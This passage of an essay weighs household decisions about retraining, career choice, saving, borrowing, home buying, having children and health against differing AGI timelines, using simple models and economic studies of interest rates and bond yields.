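Retraining in advance is harder to justify. A hypothetical office worker 20 years from retirement could spend two years training without pay for a job that AI can't do, which pays 85% of her present salary. If she stays and AI takes her job, she will live on half her present pay. Assuming the risk to her job is the same each year, retraining now makes her better off only if the chance of AI taking her job within ten years is more than about 51%.

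If companies adopt AGI immediately, someone who gives it a 60% chance of arriving within ten years would just pass that threshold, and someone who gives it 25% would not. If adoption is as slow as Astral Codex Ten expects, neither would come close to it unless her job is unusually exposed. She can also wait and retrain after losing her job, when two years of study would mean giving up half her present pay instead of all of it. The best reason to retrain early is that many others may apply for the same training later, or a college or employer may be less willing to accept her when she is older.

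People choosing their first occupation don't have to give up an existing salary, so they can give more weight to the risk of automation. The table compares two 30-year careers. One pays a full salary until AI takes the job and half as much afterwards, and the other pays a lower salary that AI doesn't affect. The table shows the largest pay cut worth accepting for the safer career.

| How quickly employers adopt AGI | AGI within ten years at 60% | At 25% |
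|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 33% | 17% |
| As slowly as Astral Codex Ten expects | 14% | 6% |

The safer job makes sense both for someone who thinks AGI within ten years is likely and for someone who thinks it is only possible, if it pays nearly as well and they would like it as much. They disagree when the difference in pay is larger. How fast employers adopt AI matters about as much to their choice as the chance of AGI. Aptitude could easily matter more than either, since someone who is good at law and dislikes nursing may earn more over her life as a lawyer, even if AI shortens her career.

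It is also hard to tell which jobs are safe. If AI keeps improving fastest at work that computers can check, it should take longer to replace people in management, medical judgement and other work where results are slow to appear and experts disagree about what counts as a good one. Physical work in unpredictable places is harder still to automate. Other jobs may last because the law requires a person to take responsibility, or because clients want to deal with a person.

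These differences may not last for a whole career. Automated researchers could find ways to train AI for messier jobs, or to build better robots, sooner than present trends suggest. Someone who thinks AGI is likely should therefore be less confident that a job that looks safe today will still be safe in 2045. Displaced office workers could also crowd into the safer occupations and push down pay.

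Pay could instead rise for a time. Epoch AI used an economic model to estimate that, as AI approaches full automation, the value of an extra hour of human work could rise about tenfold, because people would be doing the few tasks that limit total output. Workers wouldn't necessarily receive that value. During the Industrial Revolution, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%.

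## Saving, borrowing and family plans

In industrial Britain, pay rose far more slowly than output. If AGI has the same effect, people who own assets will do better than people who rely on wages. Yet the best-known advice about AGI and money is to stop saving. In January 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, saying "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026).

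Musk expects AI and robots to end scarcity. VnExpress' *World's richest man Elon Musk says saving for retirement will soon be* reports that he made his advice on retirement saving conditional on his predictions coming true and warned of a "bumpy" transition with social instability. Shortly before SpaceX's stock market listing in June made him the world's first trillionaire, he was still saying that money would one day not matter (Rogelberg, 2026). Most people, unlike Musk, can't afford to stop saving and then find that he was wrong.

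Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, answered that even AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. She is also optimistic about AI, but she acts on that optimism by saving in an index fund.

### How much to save if savings may not matter

The advice to stop saving also appeals to people who expect a catastrophe, because they don't expect to live to spend the money. Both groups may be right that savings will probably turn out useless, but that doesn't mean they should save nothing.

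Suppose a person has 100 to split between spending now and saving for retirement, and her savings earn no interest. Her satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so doubling her spending is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. Let q be the probability that savings still matter when she retires. If she saves s, her expected satisfaction is ln(100 − s) + q ln(s). This is highest when 1/(100 − s) = q/s, which gives s = 100q/(1 + q).

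She should save 50 if q is 1, 43 if q is 0.75, and 29 if q is 0.4. The last two values fit someone who is ten years from retirement, gives AGI a 25% or 60% chance of arriving by then, and is sure it would make savings worthless. Even at 60%, she should save more than half as much as someone who ignores AGI. Interest wouldn't change these amounts, because with logarithmic utility a higher return makes saving more rewarding and less necessary to the same degree.

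The amounts depend on how far away retirement is and how AGI affects savings. The table assumes that in each year before AGI arrives, the chance of it arriving is the same.

| | AGI within ten years at 60% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Retires in 10 years, AGI always makes savings worthless | 29 | 43 |
| Retires in 10 years, AGI does so half the time | 41 | 47 |
| Retires in 30 years, AGI always makes savings worthless | 6 | 30 |
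| Retires in 30 years, AGI does so half the time | 35 | 42 |

Musk's advice is nearly right only in the third row, for a younger person who thinks AGI is likely and has no doubt about its effect on money. The logarithm rules out saving nothing if a person has no other income in old age, because it makes zero income infinitely bad. With a state pension worth 20, the best amount to save falls from 29 to 14 for the person with a q of 0.4, and to zero for anyone with a q below 0.2.

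### Why AGI could be a reason to save more

In the cases so far, AGI only makes savings less useful. It could also make them more useful, by cutting wages or raising the return on capital. The next table is for a worker who earns 100 now and would earn the same later without AGI, so she would have no reason to save or borrow. In some cases AGI cuts her later pay to 20, and in the others it makes money irrelevant, through abundance or catastrophe.

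| What AGI does | AGI at 25% | AGI at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes money irrelevant | borrow 14 | borrow 43 |
| Cuts her pay in one case in ten | borrow 5 | borrow 8 |
| Cuts her pay in one case in five | neither | neither |
| Cuts her pay in half of cases | save 10 | save 16 |
| Always cuts her pay | save 20 | save 32 |
| Always cuts her pay and triples her savings | save 26 | save 38 |

Whether someone should save or borrow depends on how likely AGI is to leave her poorer if it arrives. A unit of savings is worth five times as much to her if she is living on 20 as it is if she is living on 100. She should therefore save if AGI would reduce her from 100 to 20 in more than one case in five, even if her savings would be useless in the other cases. Above that share, the more likely she thinks AGI is, the more she should save. Two people can agree on the date of AGI and still need opposite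 financial plans because they expect different things to happen afterwards.

Someone worried about a hard transition also needs some savings she can withdraw before retirement, because a pension she can't touch until she is 65 won't help if she loses her job at 45.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason to save more. In its model, AI takes over all human labour, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household that is 10% richer than another when this happens gets 10% more of the AI labour. Every household therefore saves more to get a larger share, but because they all do, no household's share grows and they all have less to spend in the meantime.

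In Maresca's model, owning capital brings a claim on future AI labour, so lenders demand much more interest to hold bonds instead. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% if wealth makes no difference to who gets the AI labour. Maresca assumes this link between wealth and control of AI labour, and doesn't derive it from how companies or governments would behave. He also assumes that every household shares the AI forecasts of Metaculus users or of Ajeya Cotra, though he admits that most real households probably expect nothing like that.

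### What interest rates say about the forecasts

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors expected AGI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise, whether those investors expected prosperity or extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead soon. When they save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest.

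Economists usually write this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including the chance that they die), g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

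Actual rates have been far lower. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that the 30-year real rate in the United States rose from below zero at the start of spring 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year. By 31 March 2026 it had reached 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was the highest rate in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below where it would be if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

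The argument holds only if real interest rates follow growth in practice. Chow and colleagues found that they do, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. None of those countries has sustained growth near 30% a year, so the prediction for AGI extrapolates far beyond the data.

The formula also assumes that investors know what growth will be. The next table treats AGI's arrival date as uncertain and shows the 30-year real interest rate if growth is 2% until AGI arrives and then jumps, with a constant yearly chance of arrival. Without AGI, the rate would be 3%.

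| Growth after AGI | AGI within ten years at 25% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 30% a year | 5.5% | 10.8% |

If this model is roughly right, investors don't believe both that AGI is likely within ten years and that it will bring 30% growth. But a 25% chance of AGI followed by 5% growth would add only 0.8 points to interest rates, which nobody could separate from the other things that move them. The American rate rose by more than that between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Halperin thinks central banks fighting inflation probably caused the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing to build data centres may be adding to it. He agrees that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Low rates are therefore much better evidence against explosive growth than against AGI by 2036.

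Some economists doubt that rates would rise, because if only a few people gain from AGI, everyone else still has reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise if the people who gained saved less. In Maresca's first model, expecting AGI could send rates above 10%. In his second, AGI's arrival raises growth from 2% to 11% but pushes the safe interest rate down to nearly zero. The result depends on who gets the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary, in which he advises caution in using bond yields to judge what markets expect.

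*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) raises another objection, that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth consists of. Extra money in 2040 will be worth little to people if growth mainly brings more of what they already buy, but they have good reason to save now if it brings goods that don't exist yet, such as extra decades of healthy life.

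### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines the yields on American government bonds (the interest rates implied by their prices) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise.

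The two economists then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later at the time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13. They repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they put the probability of so large a fall arising by chance at 0.7% over the six weeks centred on a release and 4% over twelve weeks. With so few releases, the result is somewhat fragile, and dropping certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant. However, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise around the release of models that anyone can download.

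Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release made investors expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year, or lowered the yearly probability they assign to an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI may enrich people who save most of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI may instead make government debt safer by improving public finances. The price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases, which is some evidence against that idea.

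The study is good evidence that investors react to AI news, but it doesn't show when they expect AGI, because the fall in yields is consistent with either higher or lower expected growth. A household shouldn't count on AGI to raise or lower interest rates.

### Bets and loans

Anyone who thinks investors underrate AGI can try to profit from it. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing while rates are low, or betting that rates will rise. People who expect AGI soon often refuse offers of such loans or bets, which can make it look as if they don't believe their own forecasts.

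When Jurkovic published his career advice for three-year timelines, a reader offered to bet him that superintelligence wouldn't arrive by mid-2029. Mid-2029 was Jurkovic's median date, so by his forecast he had about an even chance of winning. He declined because he wasn't sure that, after superintelligence, people would still be alive, money would have value, or anyone would honour the agreement.

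His refusal makes sense if he would win mostly in worlds where money is worth less. Let v be the value of a dollar he wins compared with a dollar he loses. An even bet is worth taking only if his chance of winning is above 1/(1 + v). He needs a 67% chance if winnings are worth half as much, and an 80% chance if they are worth a quarter as much. The reader partly accepted this and proposed a different bet, for $10,000 adjusted for inflation, with a later deadline of the end of 2029 that could be extended further. This raises the believer's chance of winning. Investors who bet on rising interest rates have the same problem, so even those convinced that AGI is near may not push rates up far.

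A loan avoids the problem by paying the believer first. A sceptic could lend $10,000 now and receive $20,000 at the end of 2029, but only if superintelligence hasn't arrived. Anyone who thinks it has more than a 50% chance of arriving by then should want this deal, provided they could repay the money. The sceptic has to trust that they could, and few people will lend to a stranger on those terms.

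An ordinary loan is due whether or not AGI arrives. The worst case for a borrower is that AGI takes her job while the courts still enforce her debts. At 20% annual interest, an unpaid credit card debt doubles in under four years. Someone who pauses her pension contributions for a year loses that year's contributions and can then resume, but she can't undo spending borrowed money that she expected never to repay.

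### Buying a home

A mortgage is a large debt, but the home it pays for is still useful after AGI. Suppose the fees for buying and later selling a home total 8% of its price, and owning saves 2% of the price a year compared with renting. A cautious buyer would count only the savings she makes before AGI arrives.

| Planned stay | Net gain from buying, AGI within ten years at 60% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|
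| 5 years | 0% of the price | 1% |
| 10 years | 5% | 9% |

Whether to buy a home depends more on how long someone expects to stay than on whether AGI is likely or only possible. In either case, someone who plans to stay for ten years should buy, while someone who plans to stay for five gains little from buying.

The forecast matters more to how she finances the purchase. If Chow and colleagues are right and rates rise, a fixed-rate mortgage protects her. On a new 30-year loan, a rise from 6% to 8% increases the monthly payment by 22%. If rates fall instead, she can often refinance, though some lenders charge for it. A smaller loan and a year of payments in savings would help her keep the home if she lost her job. Without them, she might have to sell at the same time as many other office workers in her city.

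### Having children

People who expect AGI soon sometimes wonder whether to delay having children. Having a child is irreversible, but a couple who keep waiting will eventually be unable to have one. Which of these should worry them more depends mainly on their age.

In a hypothetical case, a woman has a 60% chance of having a child if she starts trying now and a 40% chance if she waits three years. If she changes her mind while waiting, she avoids having a child she would regret. If having a child she regretted would be as bad as having one she wanted would be good, she should wait only if she sees more than a 25% chance that the next three years will turn her against having one. For a younger woman whose chance falls only from 80% to 78%, the threshold is about 2%, so even a small doubt is enough reason to wait.

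These thresholds aren't probabilities of AGI, so someone can think AGI is likely and still expect a child born today to live well, because they expect AGI to go well or value the years before it. If they put the chance of AGI within ten years at 60%, and the chance that it would be fatal at 10%, the chance of a fatal outcome in that time is 6%. If they put the chance of AGI at 25% instead, it is 2.5%. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover next year alone at about 10%, and a couple who share that view could reasonably reach a different decision. Much of the value of family life also comes early, unlike that of a project that is useful only when finished.

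Parents can keep their financial plans flexible. A child born now would reach university age in about 2044. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant, the chance that it hasn't arrived by then is 19% for someone who thinks AGI within ten years is likely and 60% for someone who thinks it only possible. Both have reason to hesitate before putting money into an account that pays only for tuition, unless the tax advantages are large, because ordinary savings could also help the child through a difficult transition to AGI.

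### Health

People invest less in themselves when they expect shorter lives. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that shortens life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Some people in Malawi had underestimated how long they would live and lost income as a result. After researchers gave them accurate information, they invested more in their farms and livestock.

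Pessimism about AGI could do as much harm, and it isn't clear that AGI makes health less valuable. Suppose a habit lowers a person's risk of dying in the next ten years from 3% to 2%, and she would otherwise live another 40 years. Without AGI, the habit adds 0.40 years to her life on average. Suppose also that AGI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon and a 20% chance of bringing medicine that adds 40 years to her life. The habit then adds 0.41 years if the chance of AGI is 25%, and 0.42 if it is 60%, because the chance of a much longer life slightly outweighs the chance of a much shorter one. These proportions are guesses, but neglecting one's health would make sense only if the forecast were both early and very bleak.

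Musk also predicted that within five years everyone would have better medical care than anyone has today. Even someone with high blood pressure who believes him should keep treating it, because future medicine may not be able to reverse a stroke that happens in the meantime.
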